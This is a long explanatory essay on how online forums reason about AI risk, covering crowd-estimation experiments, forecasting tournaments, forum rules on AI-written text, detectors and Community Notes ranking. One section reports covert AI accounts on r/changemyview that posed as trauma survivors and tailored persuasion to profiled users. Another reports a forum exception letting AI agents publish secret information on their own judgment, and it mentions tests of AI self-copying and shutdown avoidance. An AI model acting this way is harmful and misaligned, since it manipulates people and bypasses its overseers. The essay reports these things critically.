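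Becker and his co-authors also ran a much larger experiment, first published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online, asked them to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal, and paid them for accuracy. Everyone answered three times. 320 people worked alone, and the other 1,040 belonged to networks of 40 and saw the average guess of their neighbours between answers. In the 13 decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in the 13 centralised ones, one person, chosen at random, had far more than anyone else.

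| Condition | Change in error of the group's mean | Change in error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | No significant change | No significant change |
| Decentralised network | −10% | −12% |
| Centralised, central person pulls towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Centralised, central person pulls away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

In the decentralised networks, the average member's error fell by 23%, compared with 3% for people working alone. The groups improved because people who started close to the truth changed their answers less, which moved the others' answers towards theirs. This depends on the more stubborn people being more accurate. They were, on average, when making estimates about jars of sweets, but someone who has argued for ten years that AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone, may be stubborn for reasons other than being right.

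In the centralised networks, the group's estimate moved towards the first guess of the person in the middle. How far it moved correlated at 0.92 with how far that person's first guess was from the group's. Averaged over all the questions, these networks' estimates didn't reliably get better or worse.

### A forum with a few high-karma authors

A forum is closer to Becker's centralised networks in its effects on opinion, even though anyone can reply to anyone else. Thousands of people read a post by a well-known author, while a newcomer's comment may reach a dozen, and early votes widen the gap.

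Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, describe such influence with a simple formula:

new group estimate = *w* × central person's estimate + (1 − *w*) × average of everyone's estimates

Members of the hypothetical forum put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 37% on average. If a famous author there says 80% and *w* is one third, the group's estimate rises to about 51%. If the author says 10%, it falls to 28%. The members might have good reason to change their estimates, but the formula would give the same result if the author had offered no reasons.

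Becker's team picked the central person at random, whereas forum authors earn their karma, so they may well know more than the average member. That helps only if they know more about the question at hand. Someone who built up karma with essays on neural networks has the same large audience when he writes about bioweapons, while a biologist who has worked on bioweapons tests starts with almost no audience.

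Central influence can help when a few people are far off. Suppose nine members expect AI to match human abilities in 5 years and the tenth says 500. The mean is 54.5 years, which nobody believes, and giving extra weight to a member picked at random would usually bring the mean closer to 5. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that centralised groups tended to do better when a few very high guesses skewed the distribution, while decentralised groups tended to do better when the guesses were evenly spread.

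### Three minutes of chat

The students in Zurich and the people in Becker's networks exchanged only numbers, but forum members exchange arguments. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) compared the two kinds of exchange. They put 4,000 people in groups of 20 and gave each group one question. Half the groups discussed it in a chatroom for three minutes, and the other half spent the same time looking at each other's numbers and revising their own.

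Chat made the group's average more accurate in 54% of groups, and exchanging numbers did so in 45%. Neither rate differed reliably from 50%. The effect of chat depended on people's first guesses. Chat helped 69% of the time when most of those guesses were on the same side of the group's average as the truth, but only 40% of the time when most were on the other side.

The five guesses about the model's test score show why. The true score, 60, is below the average guess of 63, but only two of the five members guessed below 63. If a randomly chosen member dominates the conversation, that person will probably pull the group's estimate up, away from the true score.

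In the experiment, the person who sent the most messages tended to have that kind of influence. Groups improved significantly more often when this person's first guess lay in the right direction. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, with a correlation of only about 0.05 between talking and accuracy. A forum member who writes a fifth of the comments in a busy thread may therefore sway the group without being much more accurate than anyone else.

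The participants were strangers who had three minutes to answer a question with a known answer. Members of a forum know each other's reputations, and Becker and colleagues suggest that status could make influence even more unequal in real groups. Forum members also have time to look things up, which should help the person who has found the evidence.

### How researchers score a discussion

Most of the important questions about AI risk have no known answer, so researchers can't check a group's conclusion against the truth. They can instead score the discussion's deliberation quality, which is the extent to which participants give reasons, answer objections, use evidence and treat opponents with respect.

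Political scientists designed the Discourse Quality Index, a well-known system for scoring debates in parliaments. Coders read each speech and grade separately whether the speaker gives reasons and links them to the conclusion, whether those reasons appeal to more than one group's interests, how the speaker treats opponents and their arguments, and whether the speaker offers a compromise. A second coder usually grades some of the same speeches so that the researchers can check whether the two agree.

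Software can score far more text than human raters can. In *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (Berry and Taylor, 2017), professional raters graded 100,000 comments from public Facebook pages. They gave a 1 to spam, aggression and irrelevant remarks, a 3 to original opinions or questions that kept the conversation going, and a 5 to in-depth comments well worth reading. A program then learned to predict from the text alone whether a comment deserved at least a 3.

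Berry and Taylor used this program in an experiment that reached 25.9 million people. For each post, Facebook randomly showed readers either the newest comments first or those with the best feedback first. Ranking by feedback raised the average predicted quality of the comments people saw from 0.20 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made the comments they wrote 50% more likely to be good, and even people who usually wrote poor comments improved.

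So the order of a thread can change how people write as well as what they read. But many low-quality comments on Facebook just tag a friend, and ranking by feedback moves those down the thread. Technical forums have few such comments, so they would probably gain less from ranking. The benefit also levelled off in discussions with more than 1,000 comments, perhaps because the comments that were popular early were too far ahead for later ones to catch up.

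The evidence on anonymity favours lasting pseudonyms, which most members of technical forums already use. In December 2013 the Huffington Post began making commenters verify their accounts, which made it harder to switch pseudonyms. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook, where most people use their real names. Researchers who analysed 45 million of the comments found that the reasoning in them became more complex after the first change and less complex after the second. Hiding people's identities can also weaken the pressure to conform. Becker describes a 1955 experiment in which people who answered anonymously followed the group significantly less than people who could see each other.

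Moderation seems to help too, but the evidence covers only part of what makes deliberation good. The notice on r/science reduced rule-breaking among newcomers, and toxic posts became more common among Trump supporters after they left Reddit and its moderators. Neither finding shows that people gave better reasons or answered more objections.

A high score also doesn't make a conclusion true. Someone in the invented thread about the safety report might have written a long, courteous comment explaining that the model failed most of the bioweapons questions, acknowledging the worry that later models might do better, and answering that the company will test those as well. A coder would probably give it high marks for its reasons and its respect for the other side, and none of these scoring systems requires the coder to open the report. The comment "Page 94: the safety filters were on" gives the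 coder much less to grade, but it shows that the longer comment's conclusion doesn't follow.

### A tournament about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to find out whether debate changes minds about extinction from AI. It ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams, some of which mixed the two groups. The organisers paid people for staying to the end and for performing well, and gave them an incentive to persuade each other.

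The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki. After months of debate and millions of words, the two groups had barely converged. Participants who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

Some participants thought the debate was thin. One said the tournament felt like a drag at times, and that they kept going partly because they had committed to it and partly for the money. Another wrote in a blog comment that only about a third of their group took part in the discussion, and that its quality was barely better than usual for the internet. These are only anecdotes, and other teams may have worked harder. But if they are typical, the lack of convergence is weaker evidence about whether good arguments can change minds, because many participants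 may never have properly considered the other side's arguments.

### Who was right about the short run?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters did so by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, compared with 24.6% for experts.

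Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, which weakens the case for concluding that the experts are also right about extinction. The superforecasters also expected less change than the experts in green technology, and there they came closer. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median expert said $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change, or one that the current trend would continue.

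The Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their long-term forecasts. Those who did well were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly. A LessWrong member who correctly predicted the last three years of AI progress deserves to be taken seriously on the next three, but the tournament gives little reason to trust that member's forecasts for 2100 more than other people's.

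Combining forecasts worked much better than picking a side. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, as the averaging example suggests. A forum could also take the median if its members wrote down their forecasts, but a ranked list of comments shows readers the most popular forecast rather than the median.

### Putting the two sides in a room

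In 2023 the same institute ran a more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, those worried about AI risk were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over several weeks they read each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. A shortage of time or effort is a much less convincing explanation for this gap than for the one in the tournament.

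The collaboration did identify some sources of the disagreement. One of the most useful questions was whether, before 2030, evaluators such as METR would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants estimated that even learning the answer would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics mostly expected any disaster to take much longer than the worried group did, which would leave more time to prevent it.

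### What the disagreement is about

If the two sides had different values, it would be no surprise that months of evidence failed to bring them together. But in *Why They Disagree*, the podcast study, values mattered less than causes and forecasts. Its researchers used language models to break down what guests had said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and sorted every premise by type. They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. These were the results for arguments about existential risk:

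| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining premises were definitions. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that AI will keep modifying itself and people won't get a second chance after a failure.

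People often leave their values unstated, so a method that works from transcripts could miss them. The researchers therefore had models fill in premises that speakers had assumed, and this step produced over 40% of the value premises in their data. But these additions are guesses about what someone meant. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point because its participants could question each other for weeks, and it also traced most of the disagreement to causes and forecasts.

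On AI companions, by contrast, guests disagreed relatively more about values and about what counts as a real relationship, although the sample was too small to be sure. Opposing conclusions actually contradicted each other in only 26% of pairs about relationships, compared with 82% of pairs about existential risk.

Experts may disagree about extinction risk from AI partly because some don't know the other side's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources.

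Discussion could fill gaps like that, but people who find the risk implausible have little reason to study it, so their scepticism may have come before their unfamiliarity. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted replied, and the safety researchers who did knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning than the other respondents. Lack of information also can't explain why the two sides in the adversarial collaboration still differed enormously after they had weeks to learn each other's case.

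### What an ordinary thread can hope for

People in the tournament had months to work on 172 questions with exact wording and dates, and there were cash prizes for accuracy. In a typical Hacker News thread, people spend an afternoon on whatever subject the top comment raises. They earn karma, which is a worse incentive than an accuracy prize because it doesn't depend on being right.

The lack of fixed questions may matter as much as the lack of time. For example, one member might write that AI is likely to end in disaster, and another might call this absurd, starting a thread of fifty replies. If the first means a 20% chance of extinction by 2100 and the second means a 5% chance of a deadly accident by 2030, they could both be right. They could find this out in two minutes if someone asked each of them for a probability, an event and a date.

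Threads are better suited to correcting facts, as gjm11 did with Apple's puzzles. But only 19% of the root disagreements about existential risk on the podcast were about present facts, so correcting every factual error would leave about four fifths of them unresolved. Ordinary commenters probably make more factual mistakes than podcast guests, so there may be more to correct in threads.

A large shift in the average opinion about extinction during a single thread is a reason for caution. Many members may be new to the subject and have just seen a good argument for the first time. If not, they moved further in an afternoon than well-informed people did in weeks of trying, and the more likely cause is that everyone was reading the same confident author.

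## What does AI-written text do to a forum that argues about AI?

A thread can look like many people agreeing when one language model wrote much of it. AI-written text, meaning posts or comments written entirely or mostly by a language model, can harm a forum in three ways. It can arrive faster than anyone can read it. The people who post it may be unable to answer questions about it. And automated accounts can use it to persuade people who think they are talking to a human.

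Volume is the most visible problem. beekthos found that Hacker News members shared their own projects 805 times a month around late 2022 and 4,199 times a month by 2026, while total submissions grew by only about 30%. AI coding tools probably explain much of the increase. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how programmers on Reddit and Hacker News discuss the subject, describes slop as work that looks competent, is easy to mass-produce, and takes much less effort to make than to check. When people post it unchecked, readers have to check it themselves.

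Good AI-written text can exhaust people too. Willy Tarreau, a programmer familiar with the Linux security list, said the list used to get two or three reports a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). That rose to about ten a week when people began sending slop, and to between five and ten a day in 2026. Most of the new reports are correct, but the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

In a July 2026 exchange with dang on Hacker News, a member called grayclhn described reviewing hundreds of AI-generated documents at work. When a document had a gap, grayclhn couldn't tell whether the author had misunderstood the subject or had just missed the model's mistake. Someone suggested pasting the document into an AI and asking it. grayclhn answered that an AI can almost never tell you why the author didn't consider something. In an argument about AI risk, the reason for such an omission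 is often what readers most need to know.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known case of covert AI persuasion on a forum took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. In April 2025 the moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for months, posting more than a thousand comments. Some accounts claimed to be rape survivors or trauma counsellors. For some replies, the researchers had a second model guess the other person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

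In a draft paper, the researchers claimed their accounts earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters. They admitted breaking the subreddit's rules on AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators called the experiment manipulation of people who hadn't consented, and Reddit's chief lawyer called it morally and legally wrong. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team dropped its plans to publish.

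Reddit let the moderators release the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*. More than two thirds of the comments adopted an identity or targeted the other person's, and nearly all claimed some kind of authority. This makes the delta rate hard to interpret. If someone changes their mind because a commenter falsely claimed to have survived an assault, the delta partly measures how well the lie worked. A delta also doesn't show that the new opinion was more accurate than the old one.

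Similar lies could work in arguments about AI risk. In the invented thread about the bioweapons test, a model could have posted as a biologist who had run such tests and found the results reassuring, and nobody could have checked the claim. But a comment that pointed to page 94 of the report would be useful whoever wrote it, because anyone could look it up.

Readers may not notice such accounts. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), researchers had models write whole Reddit-style discussions and concluded that such text could go undetected in real ones. Participants who spotted the fakes often said the writing was too polite and formal, with no slang or swearing. Those clues would help less on a technical forum, where the rules call for politeness.

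Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) report in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* that a bot made discussions cover more arguments, even when people knew it was an AI. The University of Zurich partly funded the work.

### Posts as testimony

LessWrong's rules rest largely on an argument by one of its members, TsviBT (2025). In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT writes that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words. Someone who makes a claim stakes some reputation on it. Readers can ask that person what they meant, notice when they contradict themselves, and trust them more or less next time. When someone posts a model's text as their own, TsviBT writes, "you're making me interact with nothing".

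Readers also need to know where a claim came from. TsviBT imagines someone who condemns Alice because Bob and Carol both speak badly of her, without knowing that both relied on Eve. Language models could cause the same double counting on a much larger scale. If twenty members ask the same model about extinction and each posts its answer as a personal opinion, readers see twenty seemingly independent opinions, but averaging them can't remove the errors they share.

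TsviBT thinks current models lack the kind of mind that could stand behind an assertion, but the argument works without that premise. When LessWrong's moderators changed their rules in March 2026, they pointed out that the problem arises whenever someone else wrote the text. A reader might ask why an author is so confident of a claim, and the author might have to reply that they didn't write the sentence and aren't that confident. Editing can cause this too, because a model may add or change qualifiers without the author noticing. Changing "possible" to "likely" is a serious error on a forum that tries to be calibrated.

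A member of the EA Forum objected that rules about who drafted the words miss many bad uses of AI and catch some good ones. One author might believe a model's faulty research and describe it in their own words, while another might let a model draft a post, then check and rewrite it many times. The second post may well be more accurate, so the objection is right if only accuracy matters. But the first author has at least made a claim that others can hold them to.

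The other person in the argument cared instead about knowing that no AI stood between two people talking. This person trusted votes to sort good research from bad, but said readers can't tell from votes whose words they are reading.

### What the forums allow

| Forum | Rule in 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | No generated or AI-edited comments, but no such rule for linked articles | Software that classifies comments, flags and moderators |
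| LessWrong | AI-written or heavily AI-edited text must go in a marked block, while light editing is fine | A detector that rejects posts above a set score |
| EA Forum | AI-written posts are allowed but carry a label | A detector that assigns the label, with appeals to moderators |

Hacker News had never allowed generated comments, but in 2025 the moderator dang was reluctant to add the ban to the guidelines, partly because members were handling the problem well. By December, someone was asking whether the site needed a rule against pasting in a chatbot's answer, in a thread titled *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*. The moderators added one in March 2026 that also covered AI-edited comments. usefulposter started a thread about the rule, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, which had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments a day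 later.

dang explained that the part about editing was there to protect people. He had seen members who worried about their English run a comment through ChatGPT to fix the grammar, and then get flamed for it. A member called BeetleB replied that nobody notices when someone uses AI well, so the comments that annoy people may be a small minority of the AI-assisted ones. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of AI-assisted writing, though it doesn't help the people who were getting flamed.

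LessWrong adopted its first detailed policy on AI-written text in March 2025. First-time writers couldn't submit any. Established members who used it had to add significant value, vouch for everything, avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, and spend at least one minute per 50 words. The moderators also made an exception for AI agents. An agent may post without a human partner if it has information that isn't widely known and believes that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future, even if someone wants the information kept secret.

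The moderators later concluded that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced mostly consistently on new members and very inconsistently on established ones. The 2026 rules were meant to fix this by letting members publish AI-written text in marked blocks, but the detector now treats established members' unmarked text much like a newcomer's. Members don't have to mark code or their own accounts of facts or arguments that an AI helped them find.

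The EA Forum's moderators decided against banning AI-written text and against relying on votes alone. They wrote that a ban would hurt people who find AI helpful for getting ideas across. Relying on votes, they wrote, would waste readers' time, because some posts look good until a close reading shows they contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. At first the moderators asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but careful authors disclosed too much, and some careless ones claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely touched.

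In July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) switched to automatic labels. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, scores each post, which then gets either no label or one that reads "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Authors can see the label while drafting. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would go unlabeled, which is the safer error.

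### Researchers who write with AI

One well-known safety researcher told LessWrong's moderators that the new rules seemed to cover several of his most popular posts. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to a model along with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. He expected readers to take a marked block as a sign of slop, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He suggested letting authors declare instead that they stand by a post as much as if they had written every word.

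Habryka replied that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that even some high-karma members were getting it wrong. A label such as "50% AI-written" wouldn't help much either, because readers who see "I was surprised by this result" in a post would still need to know whether anyone was surprised.

Habryka and the researcher mostly settled their disagreement. Habryka said that transcription followed by light editing didn't need a block, and another moderator reported that the researcher's posts had scored 0.0 on the site's detector. The researcher was satisfied but asked for clearer wording, since the policy as written treats human-edited AI text as AI output. An author who can't ask the moderators has to guess how they will apply the rule, and a cautious one may mark a post unnecessarily.

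Another LessWrong member wanted the site to judge AI-made research on its merits. They argued that someone who spends weeks guiding a model to a good result shouldn't have to publish it in the same kind of block as a careless essay. A moderator answered that models couldn't yet produce useful alignment research cheaply enough, and that a human expert could verify a good result and write it up.

An answer like that can go out of date quickly. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer whom Willison also quotes, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or poor for months but became good about a month before he spoke. Judging these reports on their merits makes sense because a maintainer can check whether a bug is real. The same approach could work for alignment research that comes with code and data. It works less well for an essay on what a superintelligence would want, because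 readers can't check the claims by experiment and depend more on being able to question the author.

### An "allergy" to AI prose

The July 2026 thread on Hacker News was about whether members should be able to flag linked articles as AI-generated. dang said the site had no rule against such articles, but he thought most members didn't want to read them. He described readers as developing an allergy to text that sounds like a language model. They immediately put it in what he called a low-status bucket, though they may still look at it. He expected models to adapt to this and readers to adapt in turn.

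A Hacker News member called tripzilch disliked the word "allergy" because it made the problem sound like the readers' fault. Tripzilch argued that people on the site had always disliked low-effort writing, and that AI often makes an empty article look interesting. Another member, Springtime, said that when an author doesn't disclose what they have checked, readers have to wonder about every technical claim.

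Both complaints are reasonable, and there is some evidence from newspapers for the second. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that articles a detector flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely to contain made-up claims than those it labelled human. But newspapers aren't technical blogs, and an average is weak evidence about a particular article.

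dang said he would probably make members give a reason when they flag a post, with suspected AI writing as one of the choices. A member immediately asked whether this meant that an AI-generated article was a flaggable offence. He replied that he didn't know for sure yet, but that it would follow from what he had said. The reasons could also show whether members who flag a story about AI risk object to the subject or to the prose.

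Aversion to AI-written text might bias the debate about AI. People who like the technology are probably more willing to write with it, so their articles may get flagged more often for their style. But plenty of people who worry about AI also write with it, and nobody seems to have counted how many on each side do.

### How common is it?

lcamtuf also ran Pangram on his sample of 140 top Hacker News stories from February 2026. He then read everything it had flagged and agreed with the results, apart from a couple of AI-written stories that he thought it had missed. He knew what Pangram had decided before he read them, so his agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy. He presented the results as a chart and gave no overall percentage or measured error rate.

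In the thread about beekthos's statistics, one member bet that language models had written over 20% of the blogs linked on the site. A fuller count would be cheap, since another member estimated that checking 2,000 articles a month with Pangram would cost $200 to $2,000. beekthos added the idea to a to-do list, but was wary of publicly labelling posts that only appear to be AI-written.

The figures for other places vary widely:

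| Text | Share that detectors labelled AI |
|---|---|
| 982,000 Reddit posts, January 2022 to July 2024 | About 2.5% |
| 186,000 US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | About 9%, wholly or partly |
| 1,000 US news articles and opinion pieces, 10–11 November 2026 | 18.8% |

*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites the Reddit estimate from earlier research, and the last row comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026). The rows differ in their sources and sometimes their detectors, so they can't show how fast AI writing has spread.

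*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities where people seek information with other communities, using 223,775 comments from 149 subreddits. AI-written comments grew no faster in the information-seeking communities. They could still have been common if they spread equally in both groups. One of the study's two detectors could reliably recognise only comments written by GPT-4o.

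Detection of AI-written text has held up better than some people expected. In early 2025, someone who appeared to be a LessWrong moderator thought it would stop working within months. By July 2026, the EA Forum's moderators were calling the detector Pangram remarkably accurate. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories published after their training ended. The models identified the authors about as accurately as they did for older fiction, so they weren't just relying on memorized human stories.

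### False accusations

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the posts it flags when AI-written text is rare. Suppose it catches 80% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 25 of a forum's 1,000 posts are AI-written, it flags 20 of those and about 10 human posts, so a third of the flagged posts are human-written. If 200 are AI-written, it flags 160 of those and 8 human posts, so only about 5% of the flagged posts are human-written.

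The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that an OpenAI detector flagged posts in autism subreddits more often than posts elsewhere. OpenAI built that detector to recognise text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the researchers assumed that people posting in those subreddits were autistic. The result doesn't show that Pangram has the same bias, but a forum that relies on Pangram should check for it.

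Software on Hacker News seems to catch some people who don't know they have broken the rule. dang said that most people in the disputed cases he looked into had used a tool, such as a grammar checker, that they didn't think of as AI. He admitted the site's measures were imperfect but said the moderators had no choice because AI text was flooding the site.

People vary a lot in how well they recognize AI-written text. In a test for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), one experienced judge caught 97% of AI-written stories, while four people without that experience caught between 43% and 73%. Readers can also be certain and wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes reviewers who said two books were AI-written when neither could have contained any text from a language model. The reviewers seem to have used "AI" to mean bad writing.

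Accusing someone of using AI can also be a way to dismiss their opinion. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), some students took the remark "this feels very chatgpt" as a put-down of someone's position, not a claim about who wrote the text. John Katsos studied 25 million comments from Hacker News and Reddit. According to PulseAugur's *Online discourse shows surge in 'AI slop' accusations*, an automated summary of his paper, accusations rose sharply between 2023 and 2026 and served more as social gatekeeping than as an accurate way to detect AI text.

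In the July thread, grayclhn wrote a friendly reply to a member called westurner, then decided that westurner's comment was clearly AI-written and regretted the effort. westurner denied it. Readers had no way to tell who was right, and by then nobody was discussing westurner's point, which was that people should judge an argument by its premises and form instead of by its author.

### People and moderators who need the help

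Non-native speakers have the strongest claim to an exception. dang said in 2025 that they nearly always do fine in their own words, but that someone nervous about their English couldn't know that. In July 2026 dang gave the example of a member who had got a large AI model running on a slow computer. The member's post reached first place on Hacker News, but the moderators had helped present it, which they do for few people, and dang doubted it would have got there otherwise.

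One member replied that people have always learned English by making mistakes, and should keep doing so. That is hard on someone with a useful result to report today. Machine translation doesn't solve the problem either, because dang has found that its output looks the same as AI-edited text. The EA Forum's approach seems kinder. Its moderators recommend using AI to correct grammar, and originally let non-native speakers have a model redraft a whole post if they added a note. With such a note, readers know that a model redrafted the post, and the author doesn't have to stay silent.

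AI can also do some of the moderators' work. A contributor to *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* runs a site whose small team was spending too much time arguing with new members about AI-written topics. The team set up an AI agent to scan topics, flag suspicious ones and send each author a polite explanation.

Reddit has built a more general tool called Rules Hub. Reddit's older program mostly looks for particular words and patterns, while Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post fits the intent of a rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Volunteer moderators still write the rules and choose whether the tool sends a suspect post to them for review or removes it automatically.

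Moderators from more than 700 communities tested Rules Hub before August 2026, when Reddit opened it to newly created subreddits. Reddit says the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, which would probably include r/singularity. Letting it enforce a rule against spam should be fairly safe, but a rule against "baseless speculation" would be riskier on a forum about AI, since a model might apply it to every post about extinction. Moderators can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, so they could check whether it removes more posts by people who fear AI than by people who don't.

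## Which designs would make a better place to reason about AI?

In the invented thread about the bioweapons test, the biologist's point about page 94 would have done far more good directly under the story's title than at the bottom of the page. Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), puts corrections directly under posts. It is the best-studied case of bridging-based ranking, which ranks content higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

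### How Community Notes picks a note

Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the successful notes to everyone. At first a note succeeded if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a well-organised camp could push through a note that its opponents thought was nonsense. In early 2022 the company switched to a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, set out in *Birdwatch* (2022). It predicts how each person will rate each note:

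predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" one as 0. The term μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept is how generous this rater is. The two factors are positions on a line, which software works out from the ratings alone by finding people who tend to like and dislike the same notes. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product of their factors is positive and raises the prediction. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms.

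Suppose μ and the rater intercepts are zero, and the raters have factors of +0.7 or −0.7.

| | Note intercept | Note factor | Prediction for a rater at +0.7 | Prediction for a rater at −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.66 | −0.46 |
| Bridging note | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

If nine out of ten raters are at +0.7, the partisan note has an average predicted rating of 0.55 and the bridging note has 0.48, so the partisan note would rank higher on a simple average. X uses the intercept instead. Among other conditions, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and the partisan note meets neither of these two requirements.

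The way X fits the model makes it even harder for a partisan note to succeed. The software finds the numbers that best match the real ratings, but it penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints wherever it can, and gives a note a high intercept only when viewpoints can't explain why people liked it.

### Do the notes work?

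Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on random samples of Twitter users. In one survey, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. Notes chosen by the old majority rule reduced agreement by 22%. When Twitter tried the new notes on its live site, people who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post.

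The notes also seem to be accurate, at least about COVID-19 vaccines. A 2024 study found that nearly all the notes it checked on that subject were accurate, and later papers cite the figure as 97% or 98%.

The change of rule may have altered how the volunteers behave. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared ratings from before and after the switch. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but the volunteers split less neatly into two opposing camps. A forum might welcome that combination, since people still disagreed but less along party lines. Ten independent evaluators also gave higher scores to notes from after the change, though with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance. Other things were changing on Twitter in the same months, so the new rule may not explain all of these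 differences.

### Why most notes never appear

Most proposed Community Notes never reach ordinary readers. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) found that X had shown 8.3% of the notes from the programme's first four years, after an average delay of 26 hours. Only 13.55% of the posts with a proposed note got a successful one. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) counted 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, of which X had published about 11% (91,670).

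Some good notes fail simply because too few people rate them. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on intercepts works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings of zero:

note intercept = average × *k* / (*k* + 9)

Here *k* is the number of real ratings, and the average is their mean after the model adjusts for the raters' generosity and viewpoints. A note with an average of 0.8 needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, but one with an average of 0.5 needs 36. About a third of the notes that failed on this test alone would have passed with more ratings of the same quality, but many of these notes received no more. The biologist's comment got three votes, and few corrections on a small forum would get 36 ratings.

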